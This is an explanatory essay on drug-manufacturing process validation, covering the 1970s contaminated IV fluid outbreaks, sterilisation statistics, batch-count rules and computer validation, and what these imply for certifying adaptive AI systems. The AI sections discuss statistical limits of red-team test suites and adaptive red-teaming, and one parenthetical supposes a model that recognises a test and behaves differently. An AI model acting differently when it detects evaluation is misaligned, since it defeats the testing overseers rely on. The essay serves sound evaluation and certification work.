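# Pharmaceutical process validation and the certification of adaptive AI systems

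## Why drug regulators stopped relying on tests of the finished product

Process validation means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product of the required quality. Regulators require it of drug manufacturers as part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making, controlling and documenting drugs. The requirement grew out of a series of disasters in the early 1970s, when bacteria in intravenous fluids killed hospital patients in the United States and Britain. Manufacturers already tested such fluids before selling them, but the tests did not detect the contamination.

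Certifying an AI system means formally declaring it fit for a defined task. This poses a related difficulty, because a test shows how the system behaved during the test, and some AI systems keep changing afterwards. Drug regulators have about fifty years of practice in approving processes and dealing with later changes to what they approved. How much of that practice could work for AI systems that learn depends on what each method does and what problem it solved.

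A drug company makes its product in batches. Each batch is the output of one production run, and the company releases or rejects it as a whole. Each product has a specification, which is a written list of tests and the acceptable limits for their results. The properties these tests measure are called quality attributes, and they include strength, purity and, for intravenous drugs, sterility. Strength is fairly easy to check from a sample, because a well-mixed tank has the same strength throughout. Sterility is much harder to check, because one bottle can be contaminated while the next is clean, and opening a bottle to test it makes it unusable.

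### The contaminated fluids of 1970 to 1973

In December 1970 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) began receiving reports of bloodstream infections with no obvious source. Many of the patients were healthier than those who usually get such infections. CDC's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971) counted 150 cases and nine deaths in eight hospitals between October 1970 and 1 March 1971. All eight used fluids from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45 percent of the intravenous fluids sold in the country. The bacteria were *Enterobacter cloacae* and a species known mainly as a plant pathogen. Because this unusual pair appeared in several states, the infections probably came from a common source rather than from poor handling on the wards.

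On 13 March the government told hospitals to handle the bottles differently. It did not order a full recall until 22 March, because nobody was sure that other manufacturers could supply enough fluid to replace Abbott's. By the end of the month hospitals had reported 405 patients, none of whom had fallen ill after the recall. *Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products* (Rhame, Mackel and colleagues, 1976) described 378 patients in 25 hospitals. Those are only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. When CDC republished its original report in 1997, an editorial note gave estimates of 2,000 to 8,000 infections nationwide and said that roughly a tenth of the patients in the hospitals studied had died while infected or soon after.

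The cause was a new type of bottle cap liner that Abbott had been phasing in since about March 1970. The old liner contained a disc of natural red rubber, which happened to have antibacterial properties against these two species. The new plastic-like liner had none, and Abbott apparently didn't know that the old one had been helping to keep the product sterile. After each batch came out of the autoclave, the pressurised steam chamber that sterilises the filled bottles, cooling drew bacteria up into the caps, where they survived. Bacteria were plentiful in the factory because they could grow on spilled glucose solution. CDC eventually found the epidemic strains in the fluid of 13 out of 1,825 bottles, or 0.7 percent.

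Britain's case came a year later and had a different cause. Five patients on dextrose drips died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth between 29 February and 2 March 1972. Doctors suspected the drips, and the health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, told MPs that all the solutions came from a single sub-batch (Hansard, 1972). The manufacturer was Evans Medical, a well-regarded firm. In *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973) concluded that at least four of the patients died of acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to toxins from the bacteria. They also grew some of the organisms in dextrose solution at room temperature and found about ten million per millilitre within three weeks, so a few surviving bacteria are enough to heavily contaminate a sealed bottle.

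Hugh Pennington traces the Devonport fault to the autoclave in *Bacillus cereus*, an article about a later outbreak. When Evans sterilised about 660 bottles on 6 April 1971, the lower trays did not get hot enough. The bottles tested came from the top, and those were fine. A committee under the barrister C. M. Clothier blamed human failings at the company, "ranging from simple carelessness to poor management of men and plant", in words that Joseph read out to MPs (Hansard, 12 July 1972). The committee also thought too many people regarded sterilising fluids as an easy job for unskilled men with simple equipment.

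A similar but smaller outbreak occurred in the United States in March 1973. Three patients in a Milwaukee hospital developed blood poisoning within three hours of receiving fluid made by Cutter Laboratories, and one of them died. According to CDC (1973), Cutter had made the fluid by a modified process that put the bottles under higher pressure during autoclaving. The company recalled all fluid of that type made by the modified process, and CDC expected the recall to end the problem. Cutter's other fluids, made by a different method, showed no sign of contamination, but CDC did not establish that the modification had caused it.

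### Why testing more bottles would not have been enough

Suppose that one bottle in every 100 is contaminated, and that the manufacturer tests 20 randomly chosen bottles with a test that makes no errors. Each bottle has a 0.99 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. If one bottle in 1,000 is contaminated, the batch passes 98 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of bottles the manufacturer would have to test for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one contaminated bottle.

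| Share of bottles contaminated | Chance that a test of 20 finds nothing | Bottles needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | about 3 million |

At the contamination rate CDC found in Abbott's bottles, 0.7 percent, a test of 20 bottles would pass the batch 87 times in 100. The official test at the time was worse than this idealised one. The *United States Pharmacopeia*, the country's book of drug standards, prescribed a two-step sampling scheme that missed 98 percent of lots with 1 percent contamination, according to the 1997 note in the CDC report. A second step makes a test catch fewer bad batches if it is a retest that can overrule the first. The batch would then fail only if two samples of 20 each contained a bad bottle. At 1 percent contamination, the chance of that is 0.18 × 0.18,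 or about 3 percent.

The sums also assume a random sample, but the Devonport test failed because its sample came from the part of the autoclave that worked. Hansard for 9 March 1972 records that about two-thirds of 155 recovered bottles looked clear. If a third of the batch was contaminated, 20 bottles drawn at random would all have been clean only about once in 3,000 tries, so even a modest random sample should have detected the contamination.

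A case at Kettering a few weeks later is harder to interpret. The public laboratory found organisms in two of 48 bottles of dextrose solution, while the manufacturer, Travenol, tested more than 500 and found none, as Joseph reported in Hansard for 24 May 1972. At the same contamination rate of about 4 percent, the chance of finding nothing in 500 bottles would have been less than one in 100 million. So either the bottles differed or the two laboratories' tests did. Joseph later insisted that the episode cast no doubt on the firm's products. He may have been right, but the test results alone could not show whether he was.

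The test on each bottle could also miss contamination. Laboratories traditionally took a small amount of fluid and tried to grow bacteria from it. If a half-litre bottle holds ten organisms and the laboratory draws five millilitres, it has roughly a one in ten chance of drawing any of them. After Devonport, Rycroft and Moon (1975) proposed a remedy in *An 'in-production' method for testing the sterility of infusion fluids*. They added powdered growth medium to some bottles before autoclaving, so that the whole bottle was tested, and they moved the test bottles around the autoclave from batch to batch. This addressed the small draw and the cold tray, but it still tested only a small share of the bottles, and Rycroft and Moon acknowledged the "large sampling error" in any method that does so.

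Some MPs wanted hospitals to test each bottle just before use. Joseph answered that such tests take at least 24 hours. Testing also makes a bottle unusable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in 2011 that nobody can demonstrate the absolute sterility of a lot without destroying every item in it, so assurance of sterility comes primarily from validating the process, with sterility tests in support.

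### Getting the assurance from the process

Heat kills bacteria in a regular way. At a fixed temperature, each equal stretch of time kills the same proportion of those still alive. The D-value is the time that it takes to kill 90 percent of them. If a bottle starts with N0 organisms and spends t minutes at the sterilising temperature, the expected number of survivors is

N = N0 × 10^(−t/D)

If a bottle holds 100 organisms with a D-value of one minute, one organism survives on average after two minutes. After three minutes the expected number is 0.1, so about one bottle in ten still contains a living organism. Every further minute divides the figure by ten, and it reaches one in a million at eight minutes. Real cycles are longer because engineers plan for tougher organisms. *Steam Sterilization Principles*, a technical article for users of sterilisers, gives the example of a heat-resistant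 spore with a D-value of two minutes. If there are a million of these spores at the start, the chance that any survive 20 minutes at 121°C is one in 10,000. By the same formula, reaching one in a million would take 24 minutes.

To support a claim of one in a million by testing bottles, a company would have to destroy about three million and find every one sterile (last row of the table). With steam, it can support the same claim by adding a few minutes to the cycle, because laboratories measure the D-value where there are plenty of organisms to count and then extend the line to levels too low to count.

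That is an extrapolation. It holds only if the bottle started with no more than 100 organisms, the organisms were no more heat-resistant than the ones in the laboratory, and, most importantly, every bottle spent eight minutes at temperature. If the bottles on a cold lower tray got the equivalent of one minute, the formula gives ten survivors in each of them, and testing the clean bottles on the top tray would not reveal the problem. The calculation also applies only to the fluid, so it does not cover bacteria that settle under the cap while the bottle cools, as happened with Abbott's bottles.

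Validation here means showing that such assumptions hold in a particular factory. It includes qualification, which means showing that a piece of equipment, a system or a person is fit for a defined use. For an autoclave, engineers find the spot that heats most slowly and check that bottles there still get enough heat. NHS Scotland's guidance on sterilisers, *SHTM 2010 Part 5*, has sections on the cool points of the container and the load, and on challenge studies with live microbes. The aim is a state of control, in which a process varies only within known limits and for known reasons. Evans's autoclave was not in a state of control, because its trays differed and the company did not know it. Abbott's process may well have been under control until the new liner arrived.

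### How validation entered the rules

People in the industry generally credit the idea of process validation to Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, two officials in the compliance office of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs. After the troubles with intravenous fluids, the FDA began to press manufacturers to validate their processes. Oliver Schmidt writes in a later account that the recalls had shown that testing the finished product was not enough, and that "validation" meant establishing "documented evidence" that a process consistently met defined quality characteristics. Validation at first covered sterilisation, the filling of sterile products, and water. Companies thought it applied only to large-volume injectables, such as drip bottles. The FDA soon extended it to all injectables, and over the years to nearly every product, system and procedure in the industry.

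In 1976 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, sent Senator Gaylord Nelson a report on the recalls, *Recalls of Large Volume Parenterals*. On 1 June of that year the FDA proposed separate GMP regulations for large-volume injectables, which would have become Part 212 of its rules, but it eventually withdrew the proposal. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Biologics and Sterile Drug Manufacturing* (2018) nevertheless credits the proposal with setting out formal requirements for validating and monitoring critical processes such as sterilisation. Some of those requirements were included in the general GMP rules in 1978.

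Those general rules, FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, appeared in September 1978 and took effect in March 1979. They rest on a striking legal principle. US law treats a drug as adulterated unless the methods, facilities and controls behind it conform to current good manufacturing practice. A company can therefore break the law with a bottle that is perfectly sterile. (What inspectors do about it is a later subject.)

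The proposal drew about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. Some manufacturers, especially smaller firms, argued that the changes would not improve drug quality and would cost more than they were worth. Others feared that rigid rules would discourage new technology. The FDA replied that, with few exceptions, the rules specified what a company had to achieve and gave it wide latitude in how to do so. That latitude later proved important because it allowed the regulations to apply to machines invented after 1978.

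Gorsky (2020), in *A Brief History Of Parenteral Process Validation*, identifies the most important clauses. Companies must have control procedures that "validate the performance" of any process step that might cause variation in the product. Where possible, they must base their limits for measurements during production on the past average and variability of the process. They must also review their product and production data periodically to see whether anything needs to change. Gorsky also quotes an FDA inspection programme from the same year, which defined a validated process as one "proved to do what it purports or is represented to do". Under that definition, the evidence should run from development into production and include repeated batches, but in practice many companies reduced this to three successful batches and a file.

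Manufacturers still tested the finished product, and a batch had to meet its specification before release. Clifford Broker, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the 1978 rules, described the resulting approach in *Validation in Perspective* (1981) as a balance between validated processes, checks during production and tests at the end.

By 1997, according to the note in the CDC report, the United States had seen no further large nationwide outbreak from fluids contaminated at the factory. This can't all be credited to validation, because hospitals had also improved their surveillance and the *Pharmacopeia* had tightened its tests. Injectable drugs in general still posed a risk. *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products*, a 2025 review, recounts the fungal meningitis epidemic of 2012 and 2013, in which 751 people fell ill and 64 died. Investigators traced it to a compounding centre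 in Massachusetts, a business that prepares medicines outside the usual factory system.

### Three things that "adaptive" can mean in AI

It helps to specify what changes in an adaptive AI system before asking whether methods built for autoclaves, which do not learn, suit it, because people use "adaptive" for at least three different arrangements. A model that checks camera images of filled vials and rejects those with glass particles in them can serve as an example.

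The company may use a frozen model, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) do not change during use, and retrain it every few months. Regulators also call such a model "static" or "locked". The reason for retraining may be drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance that makes earlier test results less reliable. Perhaps a new vial supplier has changed how the images look. Certification would have to establish that each new version is fit for its intended use, the defined task and conditions for which the company tested it. The old version's test results are no evidence for the new one, just as results with Abbott's old cap liner were no evidence for its replacement. To avoid starting again with every version, the certifier also needs evidence about the retraining procedure: where the data come from, which tests a new version must pass, and who can stop its release.

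Alternatively, the model may adjust its parameters after each shift, using the inspectors' corrections. Such a model is adaptive in the strict sense, and regulators also call it "dynamic". After the first update, it is no longer the exact model that the certifier tested. Certification would therefore have to establish that the model's error rate will stay within its specification as it learns, as long as the incoming data stay within stated limits. This resembles the claim about the autoclave, which also covers bottles that nobody will ever open. But the autoclave engineer can use a simple, well-tested law for how bacteria die. Nobody has an equally simple law for how a neural network's errors change as it learns, so the certifier would have to rely much more on limits to each update, frequent checks against vials whose condition is known, and the ability to restore an earlier version.

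The last arrangement is easy to miss because the model itself is frozen. An AI assistant that helps inspectors decide about doubtful vials may still behave differently in June than it did in January, because it keeps notes from earlier cases or reads documents that staff have since edited. A certifier who checks only whether the parameters are fixed will miss this. The system under test therefore has to include the model's context, which is its memory and the other material it reads. Certification would have to establish what may enter that context, who controls it, and that the system stays within its specification with any contents its intended use allows, including months of accumulated notes.

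## Proving a process by repeated runs

The oldest way to validate a drug process is to run it several times under a written plan and check the results each time. AI developers do something similar when they put a finished model through a fixed set of tests before release. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of runs, how much they differed from one another, and what the company already knew about the process.

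### Qualifying one machine

Suppose a company buys a new autoclave to sterilize bottles of intravenous fluid. Engineers qualify it in steps called installation, operational and performance qualification. They first write a protocol that fixes the tests and the acceptable results. According to the FDA's current guidance, *Process Validation* (2011), the quality unit must approve both the protocol and the final report. The quality unit is the department with independent authority to approve or reject procedures and batches.

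In installation qualification, engineers check that the machine is the one the company ordered and that it is properly connected. They compare the chamber, valves and steam supply with the design, calibrate the thermometers and gauges, and set maintenance schedules. An FDA guide to inspecting device manufacturers recommends calibrating equipment again after the validation runs. Without this second calibration, a thermometer that became inaccurate during the runs could go unnoticed.

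An equipment supplier's word is not enough to prove that a process works. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) describes a firm that used water from a deioniser, a machine that removes dissolved salts, to make a solution for the skin. The firm relied on the machine's indicator to show when it needed recharging and cleaning. But the indicator measured conductivity, which can reveal salts but not bacteria, and the product turned out to contain a pathogen.

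Operational qualification tests whether the machine works across its whole operating range. The engineers run it at its highest and lowest settings, hold the temperature for as long as production will need, and stop and restart it. Tuttnauer, an autoclave manufacturer, includes a leak test with the steam supply shut off. For models that pump out the air before letting in steam, it adds the Bowie-Dick test, which uses a special pack to show whether steam can penetrate a load.

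For performance qualification, engineers load the autoclave as they would in production and place temperature sensors among the bottles. They usually add strips of heat-resistant spores to see whether any survive. Sensors on the lower trays would have detected the cold spot in Evans's autoclave if it was there on the day of the test. Tuttnauer's procedure requires three successful cycles in a row for each loading pattern, and two passes out of three count as a failure. In its 1994 guidance for companies seeking approval of sterile drugs, *Submission Documentation for Sterilization Process Validation*, the FDA also asked for at least three consecutive successful cycles.

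The engineers keep the temperature records, the spore results and a note of every departure from the protocol. If a run fails, they have to find the cause, correct it and run the test again. The FDA expects a documented scientific reason for excluding any data. The report must end with a clear conclusion on whether the process is in a state of control.

The company then has to show that the whole process works by making full-size batches with the qualified machines, the usual staff and normal materials. The FDA calls this step process performance qualification. The names have changed over the years. For example, the 1987 guideline had no "operational" stage, while the three-part scheme appears in *Process Validation Guidance* (2004) by the GHTF, an international group working on common rules for medical devices.

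### How the evidence shrank to three batches

Under its 1978 inspection programme, the FDA asked for evidence from development through to production, including the qualification of materials, equipment, buildings and staff. In 1987 it defined validation more narrowly, as "documented evidence" that gave a "high degree of assurance" that a process would consistently yield a product meeting its specification. Gorsky finds it amazing that the earlier idea of validation as a scientific study continuing through the life of the process had disappeared.

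It had disappeared from the definition, but much of it was still in the guideline. The FDA told companies to define the product carefully and document their changes during development. It also told them to test the process under "worst case" conditions, meaning the permitted conditions in which it was most likely to fail. The FDA asked for a "sufficient number" of runs to show that the process was reproducible and to measure how much the runs varied.

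The number three appears in the guideline only in a footnote, which quotes a 1981 industry standard for sterilising medical devices with ethylene oxide gas. That standard called for at least three successful runs. In 1994, the FDA set the same minimum for autoclave cycles. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* concedes that language in the agency's past guidance helped to spread the idea of three validation batches. So a number meant for one machine with one kind of load may have become the standard for whole processes, which can vary in many more ways.

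Gorsky blames the companies' management. He writes that most people who worked on validation had no authority to treat it as continued learning about the process. Their companies saw it as a "necessary evil" required by regulation, which consisted of making three batches in a row and documenting them. Problems often arose during these "golden" batches, yet neither managers nor regulators concluded that anything was wrong with the approach.

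Witcher (2020), in *A Functional History Of Process Validation, Part 1*, also complains that most of the industry validates to satisfy regulators. He objects to the periodic retests that followed the initial runs because, when one failed, nobody could tell when the problem had begun or what to do about the product already made. Both men are consultants writing from long experience, and neither offers figures on how common these failings were.

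The FDA publicly rejected the three-batch rule before it replaced the 1987 guideline. According to *Recent Statement by FDA on Process Validation*, the agency answered "No" in January 2010 to the question of whether GMP required three successful batches. The 2011 guidance set no number either. In its questions and answers, the FDA says that validation cannot be "reduced to so simplistic a formula", and that a company needs a sound rationale for whatever number it chooses. Manufacturers were still grappling with this in late 2011, according to PharmTech's *Is Three Still the Magic Number for Process Validation?*

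Inspectors no longer accept a process merely because its batches pass every test. *Statistics and Process Validation* describes a company that the FDA criticised for accepting its qualification batches merely because they met their specifications, without examining how much the product varied within each batch. Two of the four batches had in fact produced results outside the specification, yet the company's report recommended less testing in future.

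### What clean runs prove

The arithmetic for batches is the same as for randomly chosen bottles. If each batch independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successful batches in a row is (1 − p)^n. A process that fails one time in five would be ruinous, but it still has a 51 percent chance of producing three good batches in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

To find out which failure rates a clean record can rule out, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

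p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above the 95 percent upper bound, the chance of seeing no failures in these runs would have been less than 5 percent.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Three clean batches therefore rule out only a process that fails more than 63 percent of the time. Few real processes fail nearly that often, but the evidence for this has to come from something other than the three passes. For a larger number of runs, n, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three", so halving the bound takes about twice as many runs.

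Even these figures are optimistic if the runs are too similar. Three batches made in the same week may share a delivery of raw material and a team of operators. The company has then tested its process on only one delivery, and the results may not hold if the next delivery is different.

### When three batches can be enough

A company that records only "pass" or "fail" loses most of the information in its measurements. Suppose that a tablet should contain 100 mg of a drug, that a batch average between 95 and 105 mg is acceptable, and that the first three batches average 99.6, 100.1 and 100.3 mg. All three pass, and they lie close together and far from the limits. If batch averages follow a bell curve, the standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than one batch in 100 will fall outside the limits. Counting the same three batches only as passes gave a bound of 63 in 100. Most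 of the difference comes from assuming a bell curve, and three batches are too few to check that assumption. The FDA warned in 1987 that pass/fail results may be insufficient because specific measurements allow statistical analysis.

The industry body ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, suggested several ways to choose the number of batches in a discussion paper, ISPE's *Stage 2 Process Validation*. The company first rates the risk that remains after development, based on how well it understands the product and the process and how well it controls them. It can then use one of these methods:

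| Remaining risk | Past experience | Distance from the limits | Range of results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1–2 batches | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Low | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Moderate | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| High | 10 | 14 | 9 |

The "distance" method works like the tablet example. It requires 90 to 97 percent confidence that the process average is at least three standard deviations from the nearest limit, and development batches can count towards the total number of batches. The "range" method uses the chance that the next result will fall between the lowest and highest seen so far, which is (n − 1)/(n + 1) after n batches, or 50 percent after three.

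The same low-risk process needs three batches by one method and seven by another, so the calculation doesn't settle how many to run. ISPE calls the choice of confidence level somewhat arbitrary. It bases its case for three batches in the "experience" column on the historical success of three-batch validation, which is hard to reconcile with Gorsky's account of firms that repeatedly ran into trouble with new products. ISPE is more convincing when it advises companies with severe remaining risk to go back to development, because running more batches is no substitute for understanding the process.

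That understanding can make three batches reasonable. The FDA says in *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, a policy guide for its inspectors, that a company should have identified and controlled all critical sources of variability before it makes these batches. Laboratory experiments may already have shown how moisture or mixing time affects the tablets. The full-size batches then test whether the process behaves in the factory as expected from the experiments.

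Companies also sample these batches much more heavily than routine ones. Testing three hundred tablets from different points in a batch can detect poorly mixed powder that a routine sample might miss. But because the tablets all come from the same batch, the tests reveal little about what will happen when the raw material changes.

### An AI test suite as a qualification run

A test suite for an AI model is a list of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Developers typically run it on the finished model shortly before release, so it serves as a qualification run with many small trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure bound to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is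 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model that receives 100,000 such requests a day could still answer 570 of them harmfully.

The bound is a much bigger problem for AI than for drug batches because AI is used at a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of completing AdvBench without a failure. To rule out that failure rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 2,995 prompts without a failure, but the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

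Kaur still sees some use for such tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes only 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. For very rare failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger suites and rely on other kinds of evidence. ISPE gives much the same advice to companies with a poorly understood process.

All these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, which they seldom are. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about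 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent.

The formula also shows why heavy sampling within a drug batch can't replace testing more batches. If ρ is 0.1 for tablets from the same batch, 900 tablets from three batches give about as much information as 29 independent ones. Taking more tablets from those three batches would never raise that number above 30.

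Language models add another source of variation, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures even when the prompt and settings stayed the same. The failure rate was about 5.5 percent at the setting that makes answers least random. Estimates based on only a few repetitions were close to zero and stabilized only with more. A test suite that tries each prompt once will usually miss a prompt that fails one time in 20.

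The test prompts may also not resemble real use. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A perfect score on the test set leaves some uncertainty about the wider population, and real use may differ from both. Kaur compared two red-team suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that this comparison is limited, because the queries came from ordinary users and a red-team suite should look more like an attack. But without some evidence that links the test prompts to real ones, a clean result, like one from the bottles on Evans's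 top trays, puts no upper bound on failures in use.

The drug industry's "worst case" test suggests a partial remedy. A skilled tester can adapt each prompt to the model's last answer and push where it seems weakest, instead of sending a fixed list. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it includes, because each attempt depends on the one before. That single trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose that a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would in a test of whether a model's failure rate is one in 1,000 or half that.

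The 90 and 10 percent are Kaur's illustrations, and real testers would have to measure them. For the first figure they need a reference model that is known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, so that they can see how often their method brings it out. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. (A model that recognises a test and behaves differently would also upset the calculation; that is a later subject.)

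### Starting the count again after retraining

If the model that checks images of filled vials judges 2,995 randomly chosen vials of known condition without a mistake, its error rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the company retrains the model three months later, the new version, strictly speaking, has to pass the whole test again.

Drug companies can often avoid repeating the full validation after a change. In 1987 the FDA wrote that the extent of revalidation should depend on the nature of the change. One of its examples is a firm that replaces the blender it uses to mix tablet powder. If the firm assumes that the new blender mixes like the old one, it may make tablets of very different strengths. So it has to qualify the new blender and the mixing process, but it can keep its evidence about steps that the change does not affect. Retraining an AI model can alter every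 parameter at once, which makes it much harder to identify what the change does not affect.

Some evidence can still carry over if the company compares the two versions directly. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. If they give the same verdict on 10,000 fresh images, then by the same bound they disagree on fewer than 0.03 percent of such images, and the new version's error rate is below about 0.13 percent. The confidence falls to 90 percent because this result combines two bounds. The comparison takes little work because nobody has to establish the true condition of the 10,000 vials.

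It works best when retraining has changed very little. If the company retrained the model because a new supplier's vials look different, it wants the new version to disagree with the old one on those vials. The old test images also no longer represent production. The company needs images of the new vials and inspectors to judge them, and the count for those vials starts again from zero.

The company could instead try to validate the retraining procedure, counting each retraining as one run. With four retrainings a year, a year without a bad version gives an upper bound of 53 percent on the share of retrainings that go wrong. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 retrainings without a bad version, or nearly 15 years. A software company can rehearse far more cheaply than a drug company can make batches, by repeating the retraining on data from many past dates. But rehearsals that use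 much of the same data are not independent runs, just as tablets from the same batch are not.

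## Validating computers, and the GAMP software categories

Computerised system validation means producing documented proof that a computer system used in regulated work meets its specification. It works well for programs that somebody can write out as a series of steps. It seems the most natural of the drug industry's methods for AI, because an AI model is also software, but it is harder to apply to a trained model because nobody wrote out the steps the model follows.

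### From the first inspectors' guides to the Blue Book

Drug companies were already using computers when the FDA was drafting its 1978 manufacturing rules. In May 1976 the FDA (1976) sent its inspectors a short introduction to computers, which firms used to control mixing, keep formula files and check the calibration of equipment. Some device manufacturers accepted or rejected products using test equipment that showed the operator only a green or a red light.

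The FDA told inspectors that a computer could handle almost any problem once somebody had "defined" it by breaking the solution into steps. It said a computer "merely follows written program instructions" and makes no decisions of its own. So if a computer compared readings with a limit, an inspector could check it by entering values above, at and below the limit. In a second guide, which dealt mainly with hardware, the FDA (1977) advised firms to keep backup tapes in case a burst pipe ruined the originals. It also mentioned proposed rules that would require device manufacturers to verify their programs and document the tests.

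The 1978 rules required drug companies to check the data entering and leaving their computers. Several petitioners argued that a validated system did not need such checks, but FDA turned them down. According to its *Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1982), errors could occur "even in validated systems", and insufficient checks had already led to several recalls.

In February 1983, FDA gave inspectors a much fuller guide, *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments* (1983), known in the industry as the Blue Book. Most practitioners date computer validation from it, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Perspective on Computer Validation* (2007). Much of it applied the ideas of process validation to computers. Companies were to test under worst-case conditions, so a one-hour test was not enough for a machine that had to run continuously for 14 days. They were also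 to run tests at least three times, on both software and hardware. Three runs make some sense for hardware, which can overheat or pick up electrical interference. But an ordinary program that gives the right answer once will usually give it again for the same input, so repeating a software test is much less useful than varying it.

In one of the Blue Book's examples of software faults, a program has room to record two lots of each ingredient. When a company uses three, the program combines the second and third under one lot number, so the batch record is wrong. In another, an operator changes the directions on a drug label, accidentally erases the words "100 ml" and retypes them as "150 ml". The proofreaders miss the error because they read only the part that was supposed to change.

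The FDA also made drug companies responsible for software they had bought. A certificate from the vendor was not enough, and the company had to hold enough of the test plans and results to judge the validation itself. Some programs contained secret code that the buyer "must accept on faith", so inspectors were to ask what the company had done to make sure that this code did no harm.

The FDA still had to decide which of its rules applied to computers, since it and Congress had written most of them for paper and machinery. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability To Hardware and Software* (1984) classified hardware as equipment and application software as records. A program that controls mixing, for example, resembles the master production record, the approved written instructions for making a batch. The FDA could then apply its existing controls on such records to software,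 as ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing* explains.

This solution works best when somebody can read the record. Under the Blue Book, inspectors did not need to review the code itself, because a plain-English document usually set out the program's logic. A company can store, copy and protect a trained model's parameters like any other record, but a reviewer who opens the file will find millions of numbers and no plain-English document that explains what they do.

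### One requirement in the V model

In the late 1980s companies began to apply to software the same steps they used for equipment: installation, operational and performance qualification. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, they chose this approach partly because the FDA already knew and accepted it. Software engineers already had their own tests for single units of code and for units working together, and they had to fit these tests into a scheme designed for equipment.

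An industry committee led by Ken Chapman settled on the "waterfall" model of software development, in which a team finishes the requirements before the design, the design before the code, and the code before the tests. By the mid-1990s a variation called the V model had become more popular. The left arm of the V goes down from the user's requirements to the code, with a more detailed document at each level. The right arm goes back up through the tests, each of which checks the software against the document at the same level.

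Suppose a company is writing control software for an autoclave, and one user requirement is that every bottle spend at least 15 minutes at 121°C or hotter. The table follows this requirement down the left arm and gives the matching test for each level.

| Level | What the company writes | How it checks this |
|---|---|---|
| User requirement | Every bottle spends at least 15 minutes at 121°C or hotter | Run a real load with separate sensors in the bottles that heat most slowly |
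| Functional specification | The controller reads six sensors every second. The timer runs only while the lowest reading is at least 121.0°C, and otherwise returns to zero | Send the controller simulated signals in which one sensor drops to 120°C after 14 minutes, and see whether the timer restarts |
| Design specification | One module finds the lowest reading and compares it with 121.0 | Give the module readings of 120.9, 121.0 and 121.1 |
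| Code | A few lines that carry out the comparison | Have a second programmer read them against the design |

The third row uses the three readings the FDA recommended in 1976, which are below, at and above the limit. These tests are enough evidence because the second programmer has also read the code and knows that it makes only one comparison. If the code contained a special rule for readings above 130°C, the programmer would see it and add a test.

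The company then enters the requirement in a traceability table. The requirement's row lists the matching paragraph numbers in each specification, the code module and the test numbers. An auditor can use the table to find untested requirements and code that matches no requirement. The table also helps with change control, the procedure for recording and assessing every change and, if needed, retesting the system. If the company later raises the limit to 122°C, the row shows which documents to revise and which tests to repeat.

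The V model can't correct a bad requirement. If the company had asked only for the six sensors to reach 121°C, and none of them was near a cold lower tray like the one in Evans's autoclave, the software could pass every test and bacteria could still survive. The Pharmaceutical Technology article reports an informal poll in which user requirements were the main difficulty in validating a computer system. It also expresses surprise that the industry's approach had changed so little since the 1990s, because it might sometimes be better to build a prototype first and document how it works afterwards.

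### Part 11 and the retreat from paperwork

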